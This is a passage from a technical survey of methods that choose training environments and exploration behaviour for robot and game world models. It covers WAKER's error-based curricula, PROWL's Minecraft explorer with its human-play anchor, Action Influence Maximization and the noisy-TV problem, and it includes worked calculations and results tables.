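| WAKER-M | Near uniform for 0.3 million steps, then more steep, jagged ground | More large arenas with many blocks |
| WAKER-R | Near uniform for 2 million steps, then more steep, jagged ground up to 5 million | Strong focus on large arenas with many blocks for 1 million steps, then gradually more even |

WAKER-R's curriculum, which is based on learning progress, ran roughly from easy to hard on terrain, as people often expect of such curricula, but from hard to easy in Clean Up. On terrain, the disagreement at first fell at a similar speed everywhere, and WAKER-R shifted towards steep ground once the model had mostly learned the flat ground. In Clean Up, the disagreement fell fastest in the crowded arenas from the start.

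Some of the shift in Clean Up may have nothing to do with the error scores. Domain randomisation there draws an arena size from 0 to 4, then a number of blocks from 0 up to that size, and then the colours. As a result, 46% of episodes have no blocks and only 4% have four. There are only 35 possible combinations of size, number and colour, and the error buffer, as described in the algorithm, stores one score for each. If all scores were equal, a draw from the buffer would be equally likely to pick any of them. Five combinations have no blocks and five have four, so these two cases would come up equally often.

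Together with the random draws, that would raise the share of four-block arenas from 4% to 12% and lower the share of empty ones from 46% to 21%, even if the scores carried no information. A fair control would draw uniformly from the 35 settings, but Rigter and colleagues did not test one. The Walker results don't have this problem, because two random draws of amplitude and length scale are almost never the same.

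### Working the sampler by hand

Suppose the buffer holds ten environments. Nine have an error of 0.1 and the tenth has an error of 0.5. The mean is 0.14 and the standard deviation is 0.12, so the standardised scores in WAKER-M are

$$\frac{0.1 - 0.14}{0.12} = -\tfrac{1}{3} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.5 - 0.14}{0.12} = 3.$$

At temperature 1, the outlier's share of the draws from the buffer is

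$$\frac{e^{3}}{e^{3} + 9e^{-1/3}} = \frac{20.1}{20.1 + 6.4} = 0.76.$$

If the random draws also choose among these ten, the outlier gets $0.8 \times 0.76 + 0.2 \times 0.1$, or about 63% of all episodes, and the other nine get about 4% each. The outlier would get 81% of episodes at $\eta = 0.5$ and 42% at $\eta = 1.5$, the other two temperatures that Rigter and colleagues tried.

If the outlier's error drops from 0.5 to 0.1004, the mean becomes 0.10004 and the standard deviation 0.00012. Standardising removes the scale of the differences, so the scores are again $-1/3$ and 3, and the outlier still gets 63% of all episodes, although its error is now only 0.4% above the rest.

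Standardising the errors has to remove some information about their size, because their units are arbitrary. If the exponent used the raw errors of 0.1 and 0.5, the outlier would get only 14% of the draws from the buffer, and doubling every latent coordinate would raise that to 35%. The drawback of standardising is that the sampler can't distinguish a badly neglected environment from one that is only trivially worse than its neighbours.

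This matters most late in training, when the model has learned what it can and the remaining errors may be almost equal. WAKER-M doesn't move towards uniform sampling at that point, because some environment always has the highest score, and its extra probability of being chosen doesn't shrink as the scores get closer. In a sense this fits the minimax objective, which is to reduce the largest error, however small the margin. But in the example the robot would spend 63% of its time on a difference of 0.4%, and if the difference comes from noise in the estimates, that time achieves nothing.

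The slow running average makes this worse. If new data immediately bring the outlier's true error from 0.5 down to 0.1, level with the others, its running average still starts at 0.5, and the excess halves with every 6,900 new values. The standardised score stays at exactly 3 during this decay, because one error above nine equal errors always scores 3, however small the excess. In practice the nine would differ a little. If they differ by about 0.001, the outlier's excess takes about 60,000 values to shrink to that size, and until then the robot keeps returning to that environment even though its true error is no higher than the others'.

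One outlier among ten environments is an extreme case. One among 100 is even more extreme, because it has a score of 9.9 and takes nearly all of the draws from the buffer. If the errors instead follow a bell curve, the worst tenth of the environments gets about a third of all episodes, compared with a tenth under domain randomisation. The Walker's errors are probably closer to a bell curve, since steepness varies continuously.

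One alternative is to divide each error by the mean error, much as WAKER-R does with its rates. The units still cancel. An outlier with an error of 0.5 would then get 55% of all episodes, and one with an error of 0.1004 would get 10%, the same as every other environment. But a large error common to all environments, such as one caused by an unpredictable background pattern, would push the ratios towards 1 and hide differences in how well the model predicts the ground.

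WAKER-R also has the late-training problem. Suppose all ten errors have stopped falling and the measured reductions are pure noise, five of them slightly above zero and five equally far below. Dividing by the mean absolute value turns these into scores of 1 and −1, however small the noise is. At temperature 0.5, each environment with a positive score is 55 times as likely to be drawn from the buffer as each one with a negative score, and the five with positive scores get 89% of all episodes. The second smoothing reduces the noise, but the normalisation then scales it back up. The five favoured environments should at least change over time.

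### Always taking the largest error

A more direct way to lower the largest error is to go wherever it is. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling*, describe such a rule for their system, MIST-WM. The robot first explores every environment, each of which comes with a task. The program then gives each pair $T$ a score from its recorded data $\mathcal{D}$,

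$$C_T(\mathcal{D}) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathrm{Var}\{f_m(s,a)\}_{m=1}^{M} - \log p(r \mid s,a)\Big],$$

and the robot collects more data in the pair with the highest score. The first term is the disagreement among $M$ predictors of the next state. The second is large when the model gave a low probability to the reward $r$ that the robot then received.

Because of the second term, the method isn't reward-free. This suits its purpose, which is nearly the opposite of WAKER's. MIST-WM learns a mask over the latent state that keeps only what the current task needs, whereas Rigter and colleagues want a model that will serve tasks that haven't been specified yet. Adding the two terms can also send the robot to a pair where the model has already learned the dynamics better. For example, the robot would choose a pair with a disagreement of 0.1 and a reward loss of 2 over one with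 a disagreement of 0.5 and a reward loss of 1. The formula has no weight to balance the terms, so the term that varies more across pairs will tend to determine the ranking.

MIST-WM averages over states that the robot has already recorded, while WAKER averages over imagined states, which can include ones the robot has not recorded.

Always choosing the environment with the highest score is reasonable when there are few candidates and the robot has visited them all. One set of experiments used ten variants of a scene with three cubes on a table, each changing a single property such as mass or friction. But the rule doesn't correct scores that are too low, and if the highest score can't fall, the robot never leaves that environment. A softer rule, which sometimes chooses environments with lower scores, wastes some episodes on environments that don't need them, but that is a small drawback for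 protection against both problems.

Rigter and colleagues also found that losing coverage lowers performance. When they always collected data on the steepest, most jagged terrain, the average walking score over all terrains was 653, compared with 900 for domain randomisation. Their rule is more extreme than the one in MIST-WM, which switches environments once another has a higher score.

The appendix to the MIST-WM paper gives a different rule, much closer to WAKER's. It drops the reward term from the score, rescales the disagreement so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1, and draws the environment from a Boltzmann distribution with temperature 0.1. The program picks an environment at random 30% of the time. It is unclear which rule produced the published results.

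These are the shares of all episodes that each rule would give to the outlier among the ten environments (for the maximum rule, assuming equal reward losses):

| Rule | Outlier's error 0.5 | Outlier's error 0.1004 |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 10% | 10% |
| WAKER-M | 63% | 63% |
| WAKER-M, dividing by the mean instead | 55% | 10% |
| MIST-WM, rule in the appendix | 73% | 73% |
| MIST-WM, always the maximum | 100% | 100% |

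Rescaling to the range from 0 to 1 removes the scale, as standardising does. The softer rule in the appendix differs from the maximum rule when there is a close runner-up. If a second environment had an error of 0.49, the robot would visit the two about equally often under the appendix rule. Under the maximum rule, it would visit only the first until that environment's score dropped below the second's.

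When Feng and colleagues replaced the curriculum with a random order of environments, performance fell, more so on new combinations of tasks than on single tasks. This supports having some kind of curriculum, but the experiment doesn't include the comparison needed here, between the hard rule and a soft one.

Random draws weighted by uncertainty also appear in methods that train policies directly. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses them to choose the task for which to request the next expert demonstration. It estimates uncertainty with an ensemble of policies, and a parameter $\tau$ controls how strongly that uncertainty affects the choice. At $\tau = 0$ all tasks are equally likely, and higher values concentrate the requests on the most uncertain tasks, so $\tau$ works in the opposite direction to a temperature.

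### When the list gets too long

An error buffer is a list, which works well for 35 arenas and tolerably for the Walker's two terrain settings. At 1,000 steps per episode, a run draws about 1,500 terrains at random, and about 33 of them (one in 45) fall in the steep, jagged corner of the range. WAKER can then return to those 33 terrains any number of times.

This fails with more parameters. In the four-legged robot benchmark by Gilewicz and colleagues, suppose the difficult cases are those in which all eight terrain settings lie in the top fifth of their range. A random draw would then produce one about once in 390,000 episodes. The buffer would probably never contain such a terrain, so the Boltzmann draws couldn't select it. WAKER also has no editing step like ACCEL's that could create it.

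A list also keeps a separate score for each environment, so an accurate score for one hillside does not help correct a stale score for another that is almost identical.

As future work, Rigter and colleagues propose replacing the list with function approximation, meaning a network that learns to predict the error from $\theta$. Each visited environment would supply a training example, with its parameters as the input and its disagreement as the target. The program could then generate thousands of candidate settings, predict the error for each without visiting any, and draw the next environment from the same Boltzmann distribution.

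Such a predictor's underestimates would be more harmful than its overestimates. If it overestimates the error on some terrain, the robot goes there, the program measures a low disagreement, and the prediction improves. But the robot stays away from terrain where the error is underestimated, so the mistake can persist. Random draws are the only safeguard, and they are a weak one in eight dimensions. The program also tends to choose settings where the prediction is too high, because it picks high values from a very large number of noisy predictions.

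Some designs can be borrowed from curricula for policies. *Teacher algorithms for curriculum learning of Deep RL in continuously parameterized environments* (2019) introduced ALP-GMM, which models learning progress over a continuous range of environment parameters. It starts with random environments and, after each episode, compares the reward with earlier ones to measure how much the agent's performance has changed. It then fits a mixture of Gaussians (several overlapping bell-shaped distributions) to the recent pairs of parameters and progress. To choose the next environment, it usually picks one of the Gaussians with probability proportional to its average progress and samples the environment's parameters from it. The rest of the time, it chooses the parameters at random.

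ALP-GMM samples settings from Gaussians, and these settings are usually new, so it can search between and around its successes, whereas WAKER can only return to environments it has already visited. ALP-GMM needs a reward to measure progress. The reduction in a world model's error seems like a natural replacement for that reward, and WAKER-R already computes it for each visited environment.

*ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an error predictor that already works on a large world model. It is a network of 8.2 million parameters attached to a video model of robot arms with 2.33 billion. The network takes the video model's internal features as input and predicts, for each of 640 patches of every future frame, the probability that the error there will stay below a threshold. The patch's risk is 1 minus this probability. The method combines the risks into a score for each of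 50 tasks, gives harder tasks a larger quota, and fills each quota at random from recordings of that task. With the default budget, it selects 7,298 of 18,244 candidate episodes. Liu and colleagues report better predictions after retraining on data selected this way than on data selected by reward or task-progress scores.

It also matters how the program combines the risks. Suppose that in one task the 32 patches around the gripper have a risk of 0.9 and all the others 0.05, while in a second task every patch has a risk of 0.1. The second task has the higher average, at 0.10 against 0.09, but the model fails to track the gripper in the first. ConfAL-WM can therefore also score a task by its highest-risk patches alone. Similarly, a brief, severe failure, such as a single misplaced step on otherwise easy ground, could have little effect on WAKER's average along a rollout.

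Like WAKER, ConfAL-WM needs no reward to choose its data. But it chooses among existing recordings, and it must run the video model on sample episodes from a task to score that task. It therefore provides no estimate for environments without any data, and the larger parameter spaces need such an estimate most.

*MAGELLAN* (2025) describes an agent built on a large language model that faces a very large number of goals written in words. The agent uses its language model to predict its learning progress on each goal, drawing on how the goals are related in meaning. What it learns about one goal can then inform its estimates for related goals that it has hardly practised, without an expert having to categorise them first. Terrain may not need such an elaborate method, because hillsides described by similar numbers are usually similar. The method could be more useful for environments that differ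 in what they contain, such as kitchens with different appliances, where there is no obvious way to measure how different two environments are.

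## Steering exploration inside an environment toward model failures

Choosing the right terrain for a robot achieves little if the robot falls at its first step, because the model then gets plenty of data about lying on steep ground and none about running on it. Rigter and colleagues tested how much exploration matters by pairing their curriculum with two exploration policies, one that sought out disagreement and one that acted at random. In Clean Up, with WAKER-M choosing the arenas, block-sorting policies scored 0.711 in the worst tenth of runs after disagreement-seeking exploration and 0.007 after random exploration. When domain randomisation replaced WAKER-M, the score after disagreement-seeking exploration was still 0.397, so the exploration policy mattered far more on this task than how the arenas were chosen.

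The gap was just as wide for the Hopper, a one-legged robot on hilly terrain, which scored 640 for standing after disagreement-seeking exploration and 9 after random exploration. The gap was small for the Walker's flipping task, with scores of 955 and 879 respectively, perhaps because a robot that moves at random spends much of its time tumbling.

### Training the explorer in imagination

The disagreement-seeking policy comes from Plan2Explore, which Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (2020). It works as follows:

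1. The program records a few episodes of random behaviour.
2. It trains the world model on all the data so far, along with five small networks that each predict the next image in compressed form.
3. It trains the exploration policy inside the world model. At every imagined step, the reward is the variance among the five predictions.
4. The robot follows this policy in the real environment for an episode. The program adds the recording to the data and returns to the second step.

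The reward for any one situation fades as the data accumulate, because the five predictions converge, and the policy then has to look elsewhere.

The reward has a basis in information theory. An ideal explorer would take the action whose outcome is expected to reveal the most about the model's correct parameters $w$. For a latent state $z$ and an action $a$, and with $x'$ for the next compressed image, this expected information gain is

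$$G(z, a) = H(x' \mid z, a) - H(x' \mid z, a, w).$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the next image. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the parameters were known. Each of the five networks predicts a bell curve of the same fixed width, which makes the second term a constant. The explorer can therefore raise the gain only by finding actions for which the centres of the five curves are far apart. The variance of the centres measures this spread.

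*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) already used ensemble disagreement as a reward, computing it on transitions after the agent had collected them. An agent trained this way learns to return to places that used to be novel, but by the time it gets back, the ensemble has trained on them and the disagreement has shrunk.

In imagination, the policy can head for places where the robot has never been. Suppose the nearest uncertain state is ten steps away and the robot has two possible actions at each step. If it acts at random, it will make all ten right choices once in 1,024 attempts on average. A policy trained in imagination can practise the sequence there and carry it out on the first real attempt, if the model predicts the route correctly. To test the value of planning, Sekar and colleagues tried a variant that could look only one step beyond the recorded states, and it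 performed worse.

Plan2Explore was tested on 20 simulated control tasks with camera images as input. Policies trained in its finished world model, without further data, performed nearly as well as those of Dreamer, an agent that had the task reward throughout. In another test, Dreamer collected data by controlling a simulated cheetah with a reward for running forward. The resulting model was no more useful for running backward or flipping in either direction than a model trained on random data. Plan2Explore's model beat Dreamer's on all three tasks and also did well on running forward.

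WAKER's regret bound needs an exploration policy that seeks out the model's errors, because the bound covers tasks that nobody has specified yet. If the model predicts standing perfectly but running badly, a policy that never gets the Walker running will encounter almost no error, but a later running task could still have large regret.

Plan2Explore only approximates the policy in the bound, since it maximises disagreement instead of the true error. WAKER also trains one exploration policy for all environments, whereas the bound has a separate one for each. If that policy is better at finding errors on flat ground than on steep ground, the steep ground will get too low a score. Disagreement is both the policy's reward and the environment's score, so if all the networks make the same mistake about a hillside, that mistake will raise neither the hillside's score nor the reward for the action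 that would expose it.

### Playing the real game to find failures

PROWL, which Güzel and colleagues built for Minecraft, looks for failures in the real game and rewards its explorer for errors that have actually occurred. The world model began as Wan2.1, a publicly available text-to-video network. In the first phase, Güzel and colleagues trained it on recordings of people looking for caves. They wrote the players' actions as short phrases, such as "forward jump", and used them in place of captions.

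The explorer starts as a copy of VPT, a policy that learned to play Minecraft from online videos. A second copy stays frozen and serves as the reference for human-like behaviour. (In the list of settings, the checkpoint has the name "rl-from-early-game-2x". This suggests that it had also gone through reinforcement learning, so it may play less like a person than a policy trained on videos alone.) The second phase repeats this loop:

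1. The explorer plays one episode in the real game.
2. The program scores the world model's prediction of that episode for errors in appearance and motion.
3. The program adds the trajectory to a buffer with room for 256. If the buffer is full, the trajectory with the lowest score drops out.
4. The explorer receives one reward, at the end of the episode, which is higher the worse the prediction was.
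5. After every 16 episodes, the program updates the explorer, with a penalty for departing from the reference policy.
6. After every 24 episodes, it fine-tunes the world model. Half of the training samples come from the buffer and half from the human recordings. The program then scores the whole buffer again with the updated model.

Fine-tuning changes only the roughly 280 million of the model's 1.3 billion parameters that link actions to images, which preserves what the model has learned about how Minecraft looks. The human recordings help prevent it from forgetting ordinary play. As in prioritized level replay, sampling from the buffer favours trajectories that have high scores and those that have gone unsampled for a long time.

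Rescoring the buffer matters because a trajectory that the old model got badly wrong may be easy for the new one. PROWL's score also includes the change in a trajectory's latent error since the last scoring. If that error falls from 0.8 to 0.5, this term lowers the score by 0.3, on top of the effect of the lower error itself. PROWL lowers the score because a falling error suggests that the problem is nearly solved. WAKER-R instead gives more data to environments where the error is falling fastest, because the fall suggests that more data will help.

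### The anchor to human-like play

The explorer's objective, as the main text gives it, is

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{score}(\tau)\big] - c\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s))\big].$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $\pi_\phi$ is the explorer and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight $c$ sets how heavily the explorer is penalized for behaving unlike the reference.

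The appendix omits the main text's motion term from the terminal reward, leaving only the latent error. If the experiments used this reward, the weight on motion affected only which trajectories the buffer kept and replayed, and the explorer was not directly rewarded for finding motion errors. The appendix also reverses the main text's divergence, to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$.

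The direction of the KL divergence affects the size of the penalty. If the reference swings the camera sharply 1% of the time and the explorer does so 50% of the time, the divergence is 1.61 in the main text's version and 0.64 in the appendix's. The main text's version penalises the explorer especially heavily for actions that the reference almost never takes. The appendix's version mainly penalises the explorer for dropping actions that the reference often takes, so it penalises new habits less as long as the explorer keeps the old ones. The main text and the appendix both call the penalty forward KL, a name that usually refers to the appendix's version.

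In the camera example, the swinging is worthwhile under the main text's objective if it raises the score by more than 0.8 at $c = 0.5$, or by more than 2.4 at $c = 1.5$.

Güzel and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. At 0.5, the explorer learned to spin the camera, and late in training its camera moved about twice as fast as in the runs with stronger penalties. In the successful runs, the average error in the buffer rose as the explorer found hard cases, then fell as the model learned them, but at 0.5 it stayed high.

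The spinning also kept the policy from finding new behaviour. Güzel and colleagues labelled each stretch of play by its combination of camera turning speed and buttons held down, such as turning while sprinting forward and sidestepping. They counted a combination as new if it occurred in neither the human recordings nor a control buffer of the reference policy's own play. Together, the PROWL runs found 27 new combinations, none of which came from the run with the weakest penalty.

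The game responds to camera commands in a regular way, and Güzel and colleagues describe the spinning as technically learnable. Part of the error may be impossible to remove, since a fast turn reveals terrain the model has never seen, but the motion itself is predictable. Learning to predict frantic spinning is a problem because it uses training and network capacity that could go to situations a player is likely to meet. Removing random noise from the error score would therefore not fix this failure.

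Spinning the camera was useful exploration under WAKER's bound, because the world model predicted spinning poorly and the bound covers every possible reward function, including one that rewards spinning. Using the anchor means assuming that future tasks will resemble what people do in Minecraft. This is sensible for a game, but it gives up the guarantee for tasks that require unusual behaviour.

A tight anchor also has a drawback. The explorer found fewer new combinations at an anchor weight of 1.5 than at 1.0, since it stayed closer to what the reference already does. The run that found the most used an anchor weight of 1.0 and a low motion-error weight of 0.10. Güzel and colleagues recommend this setting for broad exploration, and an anchor weight of 1.5 with a motion-error weight of 0.25 for concentrating on hard but realistic cases. In each generalisation test they report, they compare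 the baselines with PROWL's world model at whichever setting they expected to suit that test. Because the two settings differ in both weights and each was run only once, these results can't isolate the effect of the anchor.

### How far to stray from useful behaviour

Some researchers have had good results without an anchor. In *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments*, Savov, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on random play in 200 platform games, then refined it on 50 games with matching controls. For each of three games, they trained an explorer whose only reward was the model's uncertainty. The model predicts each patch of the next image as one of 1,024 codes. The reward is the average entropy (the spread of the probabilities over the codes) for the most uncertain quarter of the patches.

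They then fine-tuned the model separately on 10,000 sessions from this explorer and on 10,000 sessions of random play. The test recordings came from a skilled agent trained on each game's own reward. In the table, image fidelity is in decibels, and the response to actions is how much fidelity drops when the model receives a random action instead of the real one. Higher values are better for both measures.

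| Game | Fidelity, random data | Fidelity, explorer's data | Response to actions, random data | Response to actions, explorer's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adventure Island II | 27.8 | 33.6 | 1.24 | 2.09 |
| Super Mario Bros | 34.9 | 37.8 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Smurfs | 22.2 | 29.5 | 0.69 | 2.06 |

These gains are large, but random play is a weak baseline for a test on skilled play because it seldom gets far into a level.

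The explorer in these games learned to run forward and get past obstacles, much as a person would, rather than doing anything like camera-spinning. This is probably because of how platform games work. Savov and colleagues found that the model's uncertainty was concentrated where the image was moving, and that running forward produced more uncertainty than standing still. In Minecraft, the easiest way to make the whole image move is to spin on the spot. Whether an explorer needs an anchor seems to depend on whether the easiest way to cause errors is also useful.

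In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) also report success with error-seeking exploration. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 427 hours of data from 210 tasks and developed three signals that predict where it will fail. When they used those signals as exploration rewards, the model could adapt to an entirely new environment from as few as 50 real trajectories.

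*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared two DreamerV3 agents on 31 tasks. One collected its own data, and the other learned from the first agent's finished recordings. The second agent often did worse despite having the same data, because its policy drifted into situations that the recordings barely covered and it could not collect new data to correct the model there. In a maze, the median location on the first agent's final route appeared 650 times in the recordings, compared with 54.5 times for the second agent's route. The problem got worse when the second agent learned only from recordings of the later, more expert half of the first agent's training.

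Chen and colleagues then used Plan2Explore to collect the recordings. The broader coverage generally helped the agents that learned from recordings, and on some tasks they matched an agent that had collected its own data with the task reward. But on two hard tasks (running with a four-legged robot, and picking up and placing an object), pure exploration data, much of which was irrelevant to the task, led to much lower scores than task data. Rewarding the data-collecting agent equally for the task and for disagreement worked better for the four-legged robot, but the best balance varied from task to task. Reward-free exploration can't use such a mixture because there is no task yet, but an anchor to human play is one substitute.

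Another remedy is to return to the environment once the task is known. When the second agent could collect 10% of its data itself, it recovered the first agent's performance. An adaptive rule needed only 5.67% on average. It collected more data when the model's loss on the agent's current behaviour exceeded 1.35 times its loss on the recordings. But the rule requires four test episodes for every 5,000 environment steps in the training schedule. With 1,000-step episodes, those tests use 4,000 steps of real experience, far more than the rule saves.

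### Exploring outward from the data

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, argue that data collection should start from the behaviour already recorded and expand from there. They note that models trained on expert demonstrations tend to predict success whatever the robot is told to do. If the experts always push left in some situation, a model can predict the next image there without using the action.

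Bateman and colleagues quantify this with mutual information, which here means how much the action reveals about the next state when the current state is known. Suppose that pushing left and pushing right always lead to different states. The mutual information is 1 bit if the data contain both equally often, and 0.08 bits if 99% of the pushes go left. They prove that the benefit a learned model gets from seeing the action can't exceed the mutual information. The proof compares the benefit and the mutual information on the same distribution of states and actions, so it doesn't rule out a model that generalises well to actions missing from its data. It is a separate assumption that the model won't generalise this way, though a plausible one for a robot arm.

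Their method, Action Influence Maximization (AIM), rewards the explorer with

$$r = \log\frac{q(a \mid s, s')}{\beta(a \mid s)} + \log\frac{\rho(s)}{d(s)}.$$

In the first term, $\beta$ is how often the data contain action $a$ in state $s$, and $q$ is the probability that someone who also saw the next state $s'$ would assign to that action. The term is large for rare actions with recognisable effects and averages zero for actions with no effect. The second term favours states that are rarer in the data, $d$, than in a target distribution, $\rho$, which is uniform here.

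The ideal exploration policy reweights the existing behaviour:

$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto \beta(a \mid s)\,\exp\big(\mathbb{E}_{s'}[r]\big).$$

In the pushing example, the outcome always reveals the action, so $q = 1$. The rare push to the right has a weight of $0.01 \times 1/0.01 = 1$, and the push to the left has a weight of $0.99 \times 1/0.99 = 1$. The new policy chooses each push half the time, which raises the mutual information from 0.08 to 1 bit. An action that never occurs in the data keeps a probability of zero.

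This is also an anchor, but it changes as each round of new data widens the behaviour from which the next round starts, whereas PROWL's reference policy stays fixed. In practice, AIM has to approximate all of these probabilities with neural networks and plan over many steps, and its guarantee of improvement no longer applies.

The main experiment used Push-T, in which a simulated robot arm pushes a T-shaped block. Each world model was trained on a different mixture of 3,000 expert demonstrations and 500 added episodes, which came from various sources. The models were tested on 33-step predictions under two policies, a weak one that imitates the demonstrations and one that pushes the block away from its target. The scores are the share of pixels showing the arm's tip, or the block, that the model predicted correctly.

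| Training data | Weak policy, arm | Weak policy, block | Push-away, arm | Push-away, block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 demonstrations | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 demonstrations | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 plus 500 from AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| 3,000 plus 500 recoveries from mistakes | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.314 | 0.216 |
| 3,000 plus 500 from curiosity | 0.222 | 0.393 | 0.267 | 0.242 |
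| 3,000 plus 500 from skill discovery | 0.233 | 0.364 | 0.310 | 0.186 |

The curiosity method rewards prediction error, and skill discovery rewards behaviours that are easy to tell apart. Under the weak policy, both led to worse predictions of the arm than the demonstrations alone. Bateman and colleagues suggest that such methods create "islands" of data far from the demonstrations. The model can't connect these islands to the rest of its data, so behaviour in between remains poorly supported. With AIM, 500 extra episodes improved predictions of the arm more than 297,000 extra demonstrations did.

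For the block, however, curiosity improved the score almost as much as AIM did under the weak policy, and more than AIM did under the push-away policy. So the distant data helped with the block but not with the arm. Bateman and colleagues also report that these rival methods are competitive on other measures and with larger amounts of data. That may partly explain why Savov and colleagues, with 10,000 sessions per game, had no trouble with isolated data. Bateman and colleagues did not test Plan2Explore, so their results don't show how disagreement-seeking exploration would fare.

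It is also unclear which part of AIM accounts for its results. Removing either term of the reward left the weak-policy arm score at 0.48, so the action term, which gives the method its name, was not essential. Both reduced versions still explored outward from the existing data, which may matter more than the exact reward. Closeness to the demonstrations isn't enough by itself, since the recoveries from mistakes barely changed the arm's score.

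In Four Rooms, a small grid world, the best data came from the broad coverage of random actions with uniformly random starting positions. Random actions from a fixed start did much worse, so the advantage came mostly from being able to start anywhere, which is often possible in simulators but rarely with physical robots.

Seeking control can also make an agent explore too little. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, studied agents in a grid world with slippery ice and deadly lava. An agent rewarded only for empowerment, the influence of its actions on what happens next, never left its starting area. An agent rewarded for information explored the most but often slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the grid with far fewer deaths. AIM's action term is closely related to empowerment, but it gives less reward for an action as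 the data come to include it, which pushes the agent to explore further.

*PlayWorld* (2026) trains a robot's world model on autonomous play, in which the robot pursues goals without human control. Such play falls between demonstrations and free exploration.

None of these methods adjusts the anchor by checking whether the model is learning from what the explorer finds. PROWL could do so using its existing buffer, because it scores the same trajectories before and after each model update. It could loosen the anchor when the errors on those trajectories fall and tighten it when they stay high, as they did during the camera-spinning. But errors can also stay high because the game itself is random, and a tighter anchor wouldn't help if ordinary play runs into the same randomness.

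## When the highest error is noise that cannot be learned

A robot that seeks out prediction errors can get stuck watching television static, whether the television was already on or the robot switched it on with a remote control. Each frame is unrelated to the last, so the model's error stays high however long the robot watches. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) traces this "noisy-TV problem" to a 2018 paper by Yuri Burda and colleagues. A curriculum can similarly keep sending the robot back to an environment that is much noisier than the rest, because the error there stays the highest.

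More data reduces only some kinds of uncertainty. Suppose the Walker crosses loose gravel, where each footfall slips with probability 0.3. A model trained on little gravel data won't estimate this probability accurately, but more data will correct the estimate, so this uncertainty is reducible (or epistemic). Even with the right probability, the model still can't predict which footfall will slip, so that uncertainty is irreducible (or aleatoric).

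### How noise gets into the score

Irreducible noise doesn't affect the regret bound behind WAKER. The bound uses the total variation distance between the predicted and true distributions. If a walking robot has a 0.3 chance of slipping on each step, a model that predicts exactly that chance has a distance of zero. A policy trained inside that model experiences slips at the right rate and can learn to step carefully. Noise becomes a problem when WAKER replaces this distance with a quantity it can compute.

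Realised prediction error, which PROWL uses, compares a prediction with a single outcome. If the outcome $y$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the model predicts $m$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - m)^2\big] = (m - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2 .$$

More data can shrink only the first term. If a slip counts as 1 and a firm step as 0, a perfect model predicts 0.3 and still has an average squared error of 0.21. A curriculum that ranks environments by this error will put gravel above every environment with an error below 0.21, no matter how much gravel the robot has crossed.

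Ensemble disagreement has no such floor, because the networks predict averages and can all learn that the average is 0.3. But noise makes them slow to agree. In an idealised case, each network averages its own $n$ independent observations, and the variance among these averages is $\sigma^2/n$. If a quiet environment has $\sigma^2 = 1$ and a noisy one has $\sigma^2 = 100$, then after 1,000 observations in each, the disagreement is 0.001 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The noisy environment needs 100 times as much data, or 100,000 observations, to reach 0.001 and look equally well known.

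The two environments are equally well known after 1,000 observations, as measured by the distance used in the bound. For two bell curves of equal width, this distance depends on the gap between their centres divided by $\sigma$. An average of $n$ observations is typically off by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so $\sigma$ cancels and the distance is about 0.013 in both environments. The variance of the means ranks the noisy environment 100 times worse only because it does not divide the gap by $\sigma$.

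Plan2Explore's reward also leaves out the noise variance $\sigma^2$. For Gaussian predictions, the information gain from an observation is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 + D/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the disagreement between the networks' predictions. If $D = \sigma^2/n$ after $n$ observations, the gain is the same at every noise level. But Plan2Explore's networks assume the same fixed variance everywhere, so its reward depends only on $D$, which rises with the noise.

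The disagreement in a real ensemble can be smaller or larger than $\sigma^2/n$. WAKER's ten networks learn from the same data, so their predictions can agree on an average that is slightly wrong. Disagreement can also persist, because a network that learns in steps of fixed size keeps adjusting to the latest observations. If each network is trained on the data in its own order and moves 1% of the way towards each new outcome, the disagreement stops falling at about 0.5% of $\sigma^2$.

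### What the mistake costs

In the earlier example with ten environments, WAKER-M gave 63% of all episodes to the one outlier. Suppose that the outlier is pure noise, so that the robot's actions make no difference there and every policy has zero regret. In a run of 8.2 million steps, the outlier gets about 5.2 million. Each of the other nine environments gets about 0.34 million, compared with 0.82 million under domain randomisation. The environments that matter therefore get 59% less data, and the variance of an average estimated from the data in any one of them is 2.4 times as high.

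The noisy environment can keep this share of the data until the end of the run. It receives 15 times as much data as each of the other environments, but if its variance is 100 times theirs, its disagreement is still 6.5 times as high, and standardising the scores hides that the gap has narrowed. If its variance were only ten times theirs, the sampler would settle at giving it about ten times as much data as each of the others, which is still 53% of the total.

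A cap on any one environment's share would limit the damage. With a cap of 20%, the other nine would get 0.73 million steps each. But the cap would also apply to environments that do need a lot of data.

### Rewarding progress

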